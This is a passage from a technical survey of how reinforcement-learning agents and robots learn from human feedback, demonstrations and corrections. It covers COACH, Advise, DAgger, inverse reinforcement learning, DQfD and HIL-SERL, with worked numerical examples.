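In both tasks, the trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved. The theory that feedback depends on the current policy predicts this decline, but these trainers knew the theory. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with ordinary users for later work.

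### What convergence proofs cover

People might not give feedback that matches the advantage. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, asked what happens under three kinds of feedback:

- *reward feedback*, which is the task's immediate reward for the action
- *policy feedback*, which is 1 if the action matches the policy the trainer has in mind and 0 otherwise
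- *advantage feedback*

The original COACH can settle on a worse policy than necessary under reward or policy feedback because it ignores the discount factor, γ. Suppose going left earns 4 now and 10 on the next step, while going right earns 10 now and nothing later. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it goes left even when γ is below 0.6.

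Their variant, E-COACH, starts a new trace for each episode, lets it build up without decay and multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ:

e ← e + ∇ ln π(a | s)

w ← w + α γᵗ f e

Shah and colleagues proved that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback. With reward feedback, the trace passes each reward back to every earlier action in the episode, so each action receives credit for all the discounted reward that follows it, as in REINFORCE. With advantage feedback, the trace also passes later advantages back to earlier actions. These average to zero because the agent's choices are, on average, exactly as good as its policy, so only the action's own advantage remains.

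In the proof for policy feedback, each 1 counts as a reward. An agent that always does what the trainer wants receives 1 + γ + γ² + …, and any mistake removes a term, so the best policy is the trainer's. The sum is infinite, so the argument applies to tasks that never end. If the task ends at the goal and γ is high, the agent may again do better by circling than by finishing.

The proofs also assume that the trainer is consistent, and they guarantee only a local optimum or a saddle point, where small changes make no immediate difference even though better policies are nearby. In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH and Q-learning did well under all three feedback rules, while TAMER did poorly with reward feedback and had difficulty with advantage feedback. Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that people don't usually give the immediate reward as feedback, so the policy and advantage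 results matter more for human trainers.

### Advise: feedback as evidence

COACH treats feedback as a quantity. Advise, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping* (2013), treats it as evidence about which action is best. After an action, the teacher may say "right" or "wrong", and each label is correct with probability C. If the action is best, the probability of getting r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones is proportional to Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ. If it isn't, the probability is proportional to (1 − C)ʳCʷ. When both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

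P(best) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where Δ = r − w, the surplus of "right" over "wrong" labels. With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. If C is only 0.55, the same two labels give 0.60, and at C = 0.5 the labels carry no information.

If the agent knows that only one action is best in each state, a "right" for one action also counts against the others. Advise then gives each action a weight proportional to (C / (1 − C))^Δ. These weights form a feedback policy, which the agent combines with the policy it has learned from reward by multiplying the two probabilities for each action:

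π(a | s) ∝ π_reward(a | s) × π_feedback(a | s)

Griffith and colleagues estimated the reward-based probabilities with Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action. The agent draws a value for every action many times and counts how often each action has the highest value.

Suppose the agent can go left or right, and the teacher has given left two more "correct" labels than "incorrect" ones and has not labelled right. With C = 0.8, the feedback policy gives left a probability of 0.94 and right 0.06. If the policy learned from experience gives left 0.3 and right 0.7, the products are 0.282 and 0.042. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives left a probability of 0.87. If further experience lowers left to 0.01, its combined probability drops to about 0.14. The agent can therefore overrule the teacher once it is sure enough, without anyone having to set how fast her influence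 fades.

This depends on the teacher's errors being independent. If she is wrong about a particular state every time, ten wrong labels at C = 0.8 produce odds of about a million to one in favour of the wrong action. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues acknowledge in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015) that a person who misjudges an action once may well do so again.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the work, objected that counting labels amounts to turning them into values, which Griffith and colleagues had said they avoided. The objection is partly right, because Advise in effect adds Δ ln(C / (1 − C)) to the logarithm of each action's probability. This is much like action biasing, the method that did best in Knox and Stone's comparison, which adds predicted approval to Q. In practice, Advise sets the size of the addition from the teacher's reliability, while action biasing uses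 a weight that someone has to tune.

### Sparse and wrong feedback

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping in small versions of the games *Pac-Man* and *Frogger*. A simulated teacher gave the labels, so the researchers could control how often it responded and how often it was right. The table gives the gain in total reward over 300 episodes compared with Bayesian Q-learning alone, for *Pac-Man* and then *Frogger*.

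| Teacher's feedback | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, always right | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.77 / 0.45 |
| After 10% of actions, always right | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.16 |
| After 50% of actions, right 80% of the time | 0.25 / 0.09 | −0.18 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
| After every action, right 55% of the time | −0.33 / 0.05 | −2.87 / −0.32 | −0.47 / 0.00 | −0.01 / 0.02 |

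Sparse feedback reduced the gains for every method, but Advise still did best. With labels barely better than chance, Advise performed about as well as an agent with no teacher, while the other three methods did much worse than that agent in *Pac-Man*.

The comparison favours Advise in one respect, because it was given the teacher's true reliability. The researchers tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and didn't adjust them for the other cases. They argue that those methods have settings with no direct connection to reliability. In a larger version of *Frogger* with 33,360 states, the same settings gave the other methods almost no benefit because the teacher's influence faded too soon, while Advise still helped without adjustment.

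Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with incorrect estimates of the teacher's reliability. When the teacher was right 80% of the time but the estimate was 55%, the feedback made little difference. When the estimate was 100%, the agent learned faster than with the correct figure. An estimate of 100% is risky when feedback is rare, though, because a single "wrong" then rules out an action.

Advise keeps a separate count for every action in every state, so it can't apply a label to similar states. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaces the counts with a neural network that uses labels, which may be wrong, to estimate whether an action is best. In simulation, its average performance across several settings matched or beat that of the methods it was compared with.

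Advise has the same weakness that the dog experiment exposed in TAMER. It assumes that a label shows whether an action is best, regardless of what the agent usually does. If a teacher praises a detour because it is better than walking through the green, Advise interprets the praise as evidence that the detour is the best route.

### Human teachers and silence

Cederborg and colleagues tested Advise with 26 people, who watched videos of *Pac-Man* and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A simulated teacher that knew one winning strategy labelled the same videos. The researchers then gave the labels to Q-learning agents and measured their average score over 1,000 games on two boards:

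| Source of the labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would count as good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would count as bad | 459 | 410 |

The researchers had expected people to do worse than the simulated teacher. People did not do worse, because they accepted several ways of winning, while the simulated teacher marked any departure from its own strategy as wrong.

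On average, participants gave no label for 30% of the actions. Advise, like TAMER and COACH, learns nothing from silence. Cederborg and colleagues tried counting each silence as a "right" or a "wrong" label, and agents did better when silence counted as "right". This held even when the labels came from people who had been told that silence would count as bad.

People may naturally stay silent when they are satisfied, but the result could also be due to the fairly good play in the videos. Most actions in them were better than random. Agents did better when the researchers marked every action in the videos as good than when they marked every action as bad, although neither set of labels contained any human judgement.

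An agent could instead learn what each teacher's silence means from her habits. Suppose one teacher praises 20% of right actions and criticises 90% of wrong ones, so she is silent after 80% of right actions and 10% of wrong ones. If an action seemed equally likely to be right or wrong and she stays silent, the probability that it was right is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89. For a teacher who praises 90% of right actions and criticises 20% of wrong ones, that probability is 0.11.

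Robert Loftin, who later worked on COACH, and his colleagues accounted for such habits in an algorithm called SABL. As MacGlashan and colleagues describe it, SABL treats feedback as evidence about the policy the trainer wants, as Advise does, but it also models how often she gives explicit praise and criticism. The agent can learn these rates during training.

MacGlashan and colleagues object that SABL, too, assumes that feedback doesn't depend on the agent's current policy. Suppose a teacher criticises half of all wrong actions throughout training, but praises 90% of right actions at first and only 20% once the agent has mastered them. By the same calculation, an action she doesn't respond to has a 0.17 probability of being right early in training and a 0.62 probability later. An agent that kept using the early rates would therefore treat her later silence as a sign that the action was probably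 wrong, when it was probably right.

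## Demonstrations

A trainer who only approves or disapproves has to wait until the agent tries the right action. She can instead perform the task herself and give the agent a recording of the states she encountered and what she did in each one. The simplest way to use the recording is *behavioural cloning*, which treats it as a set of labelled examples and trains a policy to predict her action from the state. This needs no reward and works with any standard supervised learning method. An early example is ALVINN, a self-driving vehicle from 1989 steered by a neural network.

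### Why small errors compound

Supervised learning normally assumes that a program will be tested on the same kind of examples it was trained on. A cloned policy breaks this assumption because its own actions determine which states it meets next. One mistake can take it to a state the teacher never visited, where its next action is little better than a guess. For example, a good driver's recordings don't show how to get back onto the road, because she never leaves it.

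*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the example of a car that should stop at a yellow light. A driver's action is nearly always the same as it was a moment earlier, so a program that knows the previous action can predict recorded driving well by repeating that action. On the road, if the program makes a mistake, that mistake becomes the previous action and the program repeats it.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π over T steps. If the copy differs from the teacher's policy π\* in a fraction ε of the states she visits, then

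J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

The total loss can grow with the square of the task's length because a longer task gives the copy more chances to make a first mistake and more steps for that mistake to affect. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, T²ε is 100, which is the most that can be lost in 100 steps. A copy that agrees with the teacher 99% of the time therefore has no guarantee on its performance. The 1% is an average over all the steps, so the copy could be wrong every time at the first step and right at the other 99. If that first mistake puts the car in a ditch, all 100 steps are lost.

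Errors are usually more spread out. The next table gives the expected number of bad steps if the copy has a 1% chance of a mistake at every step.

| Steps in the task | Copy recovers at once | Copy never recovers | Limit T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

If the imitating policy can't recover from its mistakes, doubling the task from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples its total error. More recordings of good driving may lower the error rate, but they don't show the policy how to recover.

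### DAgger

To learn to recover, the agent needs to know what the expert would do in the states that its own mistakes lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method for collecting this information called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
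2. The learner performs the task.
3. The expert labels each state the learner reached with the action she would have taken there.
4. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.

The program repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the policy that does best in validation. The expert can share control in the early rounds, because a poor learner reaches states that a better one never would. In practice, giving the learner full control from the second round often worked best.

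The limit on the cost becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover quickly, u is small. With u = 3, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps adds at most 3 to the cost. DAgger achieves this limit, apart from a constant, if it has enough data in each round and the number of rounds is roughly proportional to uT.

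The two error rates are measured on different data. A simple policy may make more errors on DAgger's pooled data than on the expert's recordings alone, because it has to fit recovery as well as good driving. DAgger also can't help when mistakes are irreversible, because u can then be as large as T, which makes the limit T²ε again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth, even if it can ask the expert questions.

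Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A human expert provided the steering. The learner steered five times a second, using a weighted sum of the colours in a shrunken image of the screen. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Behavioural cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were so similar. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually shifts control from the expert to a random mixture of learned policies, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

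Fifteen rounds amount to about 15,000 labels, or 50 minutes of steering at five labels a second. The expert has to be available throughout training, and after the first lap she has to indicate how she would steer while the learner controls the kart. In other methods, she takes the controls when the learner goes wrong. In a second test, on *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could easily supply 5,000 labels per round. Mario trained by behavioral cloning often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped from further away and so never demonstrated how to get free. With DAgger, Mario learned to get unstuck.

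### Inferring what the demonstrator wants

A cloned policy reproduces a driver's actions without representing what she was trying to achieve. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had a program infer a reward from her driving and then learn a policy for that reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

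The features φ(s) might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. A designer lists the features, and the program looks for the weights w.

Let μ(π) be the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π. The policy's value is w · μ(π), so two policies with the same totals have the same value, whatever the weights w. A learner that matches the driver's totals therefore does as well as she does when judged by her own weights, even if it never learns them.

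The program starts a list with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the driver outscores every policy on the list by the widest margin, uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list. It repeats these steps until no weights give the driver more than a tiny lead. A person can then choose a policy from the list, or the program can mix several to get close to the driver's totals.

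One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator, for two minutes each. The car was faster than all the others, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. After 30 rounds for each style, the researchers chose a policy by inspection. The table shows the percentage of time spent in each condition, first for the driver and then for the learned policy.

| Style | In collision | In the right lane | Off the road on the right |
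|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0 / 0.01 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7 / 13.3 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 0 / 0 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0 / 0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | 29.1 / 25.5 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0 / 5.7 | 29.1 / 26.7 | 70.6 / 73.3 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0 / 5.4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

In a separate test on a grid of 16,384 cells, Abbeel and Ng's method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. It needed far fewer than a program that copied the expert's action in cells she had visited and moved at random elsewhere. But the method was given the effects of every move and solved a full reinforcement learning problem in each round, so it reduced the number of demonstrations needed but not the amount of computation.

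The two approaches give the teacher different kinds of control. With cloning, the agent learns to copy what she does in the situations she shows, including any habits unrelated to the task. An inferred reward instead lets her determine how the agent balances the listed features, even in traffic she never encountered. She can't convey concern for anything missing from the list, such as cyclists. In principle, she could later change the behaviour by editing a weight, but the result might surprise her because the weights that reproduce her driving need not reflect her actual priorities.

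Inferring a reward also depends on a competent demonstrator. Kunapuli, Odom, Shavlik and colleagues (2013), in *Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice*, gave their program recordings of a demonstrator who moved at random on a 10-by-10 grid. The program inferred a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. The researchers then added nine pieces of advice, each marking a diagonal move towards the goal as better than the other moves in one particular cell. With this advice, the program inferred a reasonable reward from the same recordings. The researchers argued that people make mistakes when demonstrating in real time but can think carefully before giving advice.

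An inferred reward can also be a starting point for other kinds of teaching. In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) used one demonstration to give a TAMER agent an initial model of approval, which reduced the feedback it needed on a 30-state grid.

### A head start for Q-learning

If the task already has a reward, demonstrations can show the agent where to find it. In the ten-junction example, one recorded successful run would replace about a million random runs.

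Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, applied this idea to Atari games. Their agent, DQfD, first trains only on recordings of human play, then plays the game itself and learns from both sources. Its neural network estimates action values, and training tries to minimize the sum of four terms:

- the *one-step error*, which is the squared gap between a value and its Q-learning target
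- the *ten-step error*, a similar gap for a target that uses the next ten rewards, so that value spreads back faster from a distant reward
- the *margin loss*, which pushes the human's action above the alternatives
- a small penalty on large network weights, to stop the network from memorizing the recordings

The margin loss is necessary because the recordings never show what most actions lead to. The network's values for those actions are arbitrary, yet the "max" in the Q-learning update would pick the highest of them and pass it back to earlier states. For a state s in which the human took action a\_E, the loss is

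max [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a\_E)

where the maximum is over all actions a, and m(a) is 0 for the human's action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the human's action has a value of 2.0 and the alternatives have values of 1.5 and 0.9. Adding the margin gives 2.0, 2.3 and 1.7, so the loss is 0.3. It falls to zero once the best alternative is at least 0.8 below the human's action.

When the agent starts playing, it keeps the recordings permanently and samples more often the examples where its estimates are least accurate. The margin loss still applies, but only to the recorded moves.

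A human played each of 42 games three to twelve times, which produced 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. If the recordings used the agent's rate of one action every four frames, this is about 6 to 84 minutes of play. During the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than a similar agent without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games. The other agent took an average of 83 million steps to catch up. In *Road Runner*, which had the fewest recorded steps, DQfD stayed ahead for 36 million steps, and then the two performed equally well.

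DQfD also beat the best published scores of several earlier agents in 11 games, including some where rewards are very rare. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it scored 4,740 against a previous best of 3,706. Demonstrations may not explain the whole gain, because many earlier agents treated all rewards above 1 as equal, while DQfD received rewards on a logarithmic scale and could tell a large bonus from a small one. The comparison with the agent without demonstrations avoids this problem because both agents used the logarithmic scale.

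In the two games where Hester and colleagues tested this, agents that had the recordings in memory but no supervised loss on the human's actions did much worse. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) later combined DQfD with a system for gathering experience on a large scale, and raised the discount factor to 0.999 so the agent could plan about ten times further ahead.

### Beating the demonstrator

A cloned policy is trained to match the expert's actions. It may smooth out some of her occasional mistakes, but it has no way to find a better plan. DAgger has the same limit because its labels also come from her. An agent designed to outperform the expert needs a measure of success other than agreement with her, and the chance to try actions she didn't take.

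DQfD learns from both demonstrations and reward. It beat the human's best recorded score in 14 of the 42 games, while a policy trained only to imitate the human did worse than the human in all of them. The 14 include *Breakout* and *Pong*, where the agent without demonstrations was already much better than this player, so DQfD's success there probably came mostly from the reward. The margin loss may have held DQfD back in other games, because it keeps favouring the human's recorded moves even when the agent has found better ones.

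DQfD's ultimate objective is still the game's score. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used the same algorithm but replaced the score with a learned reward model, so that people could choose the goal as well as provide the initial demonstrations.

### Why demonstrations spread

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell described imitation learning as successful on many large real-world problems. One reason for this success is that recordings of the task being done often exist before anyone thinks of training an agent. Hester and colleagues point out that accurate simulators are rare, but data centres and vehicles already have human or automatic controllers whose behaviour can be logged. AlphaGo, the program that beat a top human player at Go, started by learning to predict 30 million expert moves, which did not require anyone to judge its play.

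Cloning also lets the teacher finish before the agent starts learning, whereas TAMER, COACH and DAgger need a person while it learns. One set of recordings can train any number of agents, with whatever supervised learning method is best at the time. The teacher has to be able to perform the task, but doesn't have to write rules or know how the algorithm interprets praise. The agent's inputs also have to contain the information she was responding to. In most of the Atari games, the cloned policy couldn't fully predict the player's actions even on the recordings it had trained on. Hester and colleagues suggest that people may use information missing from the agent's description of the state.

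*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) still treats compounding errors as the main weakness of cloning compared with methods in which the learner acts during training. It explores ways to make those methods work with little expert data by supplementing it with other recordings.

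## Corrections and interventions

A correction tells an agent what it should have done, or at least which way to change. Its advantage over simple disapproval grows with the number of alternatives. Suppose a robot can move at 100 different speeds, and only one is right. If the teacher can only reject speeds and the robot tries them in random order, she will reject 49.5 of them on average. If she can say "faster" or "slower", the robot can try the middle of the remaining range each time and will need at most six corrections. If she names the right speed, it needs one. The gain is much smaller when an agent is choosing between four exits at a junction, so corrections are most useful for robots, whose actions are usually quantities such as speeds, angles and forces.

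Corrections also require more of the teacher, who has to know what the robot should have done, or at least in which direction it erred, and needs a way to express it. A robot arm may have seven joints and adjust its motion ten times a second, and nobody can dictate joint angles at that rate. Much of the research has therefore gone into interfaces.

### Editing and nudging actions

Early systems mostly used corrections to repair what a robot had learned from demonstrations. Najar and Chetouani describe one from 2003 in which the teacher marked the beginning and end of a corrective demonstration with two spoken commands, and another from 2009 in which the teacher could correct any wrong action while the robot reproduced a demonstration.

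Argall and colleagues (2011) let the teacher edit recorded behaviour with *advice operators*, which are numerical operations on pairs of states and actions. The teacher selects part of the recording on a screen and picks an operator from a fixed list. For example, if the robot took a bend at speeds of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, an operator that reduces speed by 20% would produce three new training examples with speeds of 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8. The teacher can correct many steps at once without calculating the new values, and her reaction time doesn't matter because she is working on a recording. However, she can only make changes that the designer put on the list.

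Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar took the idea from advice operators and turned it into a method of its own, corrective COACH, which doesn't need demonstrations. The teacher watches the agent act and signals "more" or "less" for one dimension of the action, such as steering. Suppose the policy computes the action as a weighted sum of features, a = w · f. Her signal h is +1 for "more" and −1 for "less", and the basic update is

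w ← w + α h e f

where e is a fixed step size. If the current state has a single feature with a value of 1, the weight is 0.2 and αe is 0.1, then one "more" raises the action from 0.2 to 0.3. In a related state where the feature is 0.5, the action rises from 0.10 to 0.15, so the correction carries over in part. The teacher doesn't have to know the right value. She keeps pressing until the action looks right, which takes many presses if the step is small and risks overshooting if it is large.

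With TAMER, if the trainer disapproves of steering at 0.2, the model predicts less approval for that action, but her signal doesn't indicate whether 0.1 or 0.3 would be better. TAMER also has to find the action with the highest predicted approval, which for continuous actions means searching the range or dividing it into a few options. Corrective COACH avoids this search because its policy outputs the action itself, but each dimension needs its own pair of signals, which becomes impractical for an arm with many joints.

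### Pushing a robot arm

A person can try to correct a robot arm's motion by pushing it, but most robots treat a push as a disturbance. They give way for safety, then return to their original plan, so a person who wants a mug carried lower has to keep pushing all the way to the table.

In coactive learning, which Jain and colleagues applied to robots, a correction instead changes the robot's objective. The robot proposes a trajectory, and the person returns one that is slightly better but need not be the best, for instance by moving a single point. The algorithm models her preferences as a weighted sum of known features, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, and shifts the weights towards the features of her trajectory. The robot does better the next time it performs the task.

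Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, wanted the robot to do better during the current task. Their program treats a push as evidence about the weights θ, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. Since a push lasts only a moment, the program first works out what trajectory the person seems to want, by bending the planned trajectory smoothly in the direction of the push. It assumes that she is more likely to choose a trajectory that scores well under her own weights and doesn't take much effort to bring about. After some approximations, this leads to a simple update:

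θ ← θ + α [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

Here ξ_R is the robot's planned trajectory, ξ_H is the one inferred from the push, and Φ adds up each feature along a trajectory. The robot then plans the rest of its motion with the new weights.

Suppose the features are how close the mug is to the table and how upright it is, each rated from 0 to 1 at ten points along the way. The person pushes the arm down to lower the mug, but her push also tilts it. With α = 0.1, the update is:

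| | Closeness to the table | Uprightness |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the robot's plan | 2 | 10 |
| Total for the trajectory inferred from the push | 6 | 7 |
| Difference | 4 | −3 |
| Weight before the push | 0 | 0.2 |
| Weight after the push | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The robot has learned to keep the mug low, as she wanted. But the weight on uprightness is now negative, so it will tilt the mug to increase its reward. If she noticed before the coffee spilled, a second push that restored the lost uprightness would bring this weight back to 0.2.

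Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this unintended learning. Their remedy is to update only the weight of the feature that best matches the push. In the example, that would probably be closeness to the table, which changed most, and the weight on uprightness would stay at 0.2. The rule assumes that people correct one thing at a time, so someone who wants to change both features has to push twice. If her push tilts the mug more than it lowers it, the robot may update the wrong weight. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead presents a method that learns from several pushes together, because one push may be connected to another.

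Bajcsy and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm with seven joints. The robot started with the wrong objective in three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it close to the table and keeping away from a laptop. Participants saw the desired motion, then tried to get the robot to follow it with as little pushing as possible. In all three tasks, they used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned from their pushes than when it gave way and returned to its plan. In simulations, Losey and colleagues found that the quick update did almost as well as a much slower calculation without its approximations.

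Participants in the 2017 study enforced an objective that the researchers had chosen, so the results show that people can convey an objective by pushing the robot, but not that the robot can discover their own preferences. The researchers also had to list the relevant features in advance, as Abbeel and Ng did. If the list is right, what the robot learns from a correction applies more widely than an edited trajectory would. Losey and colleagues point out that a robot corrected to move closer to one table will also move closer to a second.

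### Taking over

Interventions give the teacher full control for a while. Kelly and colleagues introduced human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) in 2018. In this method, the teacher takes control when the policy is doing badly and hands it back when she is satisfied. The program adds her actions to its training data and learns to imitate them. Unlike the expert in ordinary DAgger, she sees the effect of her own actions.

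The timing of a takeover is informative too. If the teacher let the robot continue for a minute and then stepped in, the robot was probably doing something wrong just before the takeover. One way to use this timing is to give the agent a reward of −1 at each takeover and zero otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action just before the takeover gets a value of −1, and one ten steps earlier gets about −0.35. The agent then learns to avoid whatever tends to lead to a takeover, even if the task has no reward of its own.

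Blocking an action gives the agent only negative feedback. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe a 2018 method in which a person watches an agent train and blocks catastrophic actions. The method then uses the blocked actions to train a classifier that takes over the blocking. They compare this to TAMER+RL without positive feedback, because blocking acts as strong disapproval but doesn't supply a better action.

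However, the timing of an intervention is an imperfect guide to which actions were wrong. A distracted teacher may step in late, which assigns blame to the wrong actions, or not at all, which makes a mistake look acceptable. A takeover also does not always mean disapproval. For example, operators of the robot system HIL-SERL take over often early in training to show ways of completing the task from different positions.

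### HIL-SERL

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined demonstrations, interventions and reward to train robot arms directly in the real world. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns tasks such as plugging a memory card into a computer motherboard, fitting a panel to a car dashboard and assembling a shelf. Training has three stages:

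1. A person operates the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. These train a classifier that decides from camera images whether the task is complete. The robot's reward is 1 on completion and 0 otherwise, apart from a small penalty in some tasks for using the gripper unnecessarily.
2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises while the person watches. She can take over at any time with a SpaceMouse, a controller that moves the arm in three dimensions.

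The program keeps two stores of experience, the first for demonstrations and the second for the robot's own actions. Actions a person takes during an intervention go into both. Each update draws half its examples from each store, so human actions get extra weight. If the first store holds 2,000 steps and the second holds 20,000, the program samples each demonstrated step ten times as often as each of the robot's own steps.

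HG-DAgger trains the robot to copy the person's actions. HIL-SERL instead uses those actions to learn action values, with an algorithm related to Q-learning, and trains the policy to choose actions with high values. A clumsy correction therefore loses its influence if the robot finds a better way to earn the reward. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, especially early in training, because this makes the program overestimate values and can destabilise learning. The overestimates probably arise because states the robot reached get credit for successes that the person produced.

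The robot succeeded in all 100 test trials of each individual task and in all ten attempts to assemble the whole shelf. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt onto pulleys took 6 hours. The memory card task took 1.5 hours, including 53 minutes of movement (about 32,000 steps at ten per second). Policies trained by imitation, mostly with HG-DAgger and a similar amount of human input, succeeded 49.7% of the time on average.

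The robot was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation. Imitation doesn't train a policy to be quicker than the person it copies, but discounting gives HIL-SERL a higher return for finishing sooner. For the memory card, the discount factor was 0.97 per step, so finishing in HIL-SERL's 4.8 seconds was worth about 0.23 at the start of the task, compared with about 0.08 for the imitating policy's 8.3 seconds.

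### What the corrections contributed

Luo and colleagues ran several versions of the system on three tasks, which helps separate the effects of demonstrations, corrections and reward. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

| What the robot learned from | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 demonstrations, by imitation | 12 | 35 | 46 |
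| Demonstrations and corrections, by imitation | 29 | 41 | not tested |
| Reward and 200 demonstrations | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| Reward, 20 demonstrations and corrections | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With reward alone, the robot never learned any of the tasks. With 200 demonstrations added, it learned flipping but not the other two. The full system, which also used corrections, did far better on those two with a tenth as many demonstrations, so extra demonstrations did not make up for the lack of corrections. The difference was clearest on the dashboard panel, where success rose from 0% to 100%.

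Reward also mattered. The robots that imitated demonstrations and corrections had as many training episodes and roughly as many interventions as HIL-SERL, yet succeeded in fewer than half their trials. Corrections thus seem most useful when the robot can go on to practise, because they get it past the point where it would be stuck and trial and error then makes it reliable.

Flipping is a poor test of corrections because a person can't usefully take over in the middle of a fast flip, and Luo and colleagues considered interventions in that task difficult and undesirable. For another fast task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, the robot learned from 30 demonstrations and reward, without corrections. The experiment had no version with corrections but no demonstrations, so it can't show whether corrections could replace the initial demonstrations. The 100 trials measure how reliable a trained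 policy is, but not how much results vary between training runs.

As HIL-SERL trained, the share of steps under human control fell to zero and the interventions became shorter. With HG-DAgger, the need for interventions didn't fall steadily. Someone still had to watch HIL-SERL train for an hour or more, and the robot learned each task from scratch. Luo and colleagues didn't test the method in unstructured surroundings and were unsure whether it would work for much longer tasks.

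HIL-SERL has since become a standard baseline. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares a new method with it and HG-DAgger on five real tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects. Training starts with 20 successful demonstrations and continues with SpaceMouse corrections, much as in HIL-SERL. The main difference is that the new method shapes its value estimates around the actions a person chose, to learn more from each correction.

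### Corrections in a general-purpose robot

HIL-SERL trains a separate small network for each task. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence used corrections to improve a large vision-language-action model, which produces robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. They first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations covering many tasks and robots, then improved it on individual tasks with a method called RECAP.

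The robot attempts the task many times, sometimes with an expert ready to take over. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success, as a negative number, with a very low value for failure. The program uses its predictions to estimate each action's advantage from what happens over the next 50 steps:

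advantage = −50 + (value 50 steps later) − (value now)

Suppose the value now is −200. If it is −140 after 50 steps, the robot has made 60 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +10. If it is −165, the robot has made only 35 steps' worth, so the advantage is −15. The program compares each advantage with a threshold and labels the action "positive" or "negative". The model trains on all the actions, with these labels as part of its input. When the robot later performs the task, the model is given the label "positive", so it favours the kind of action that had that label in training.

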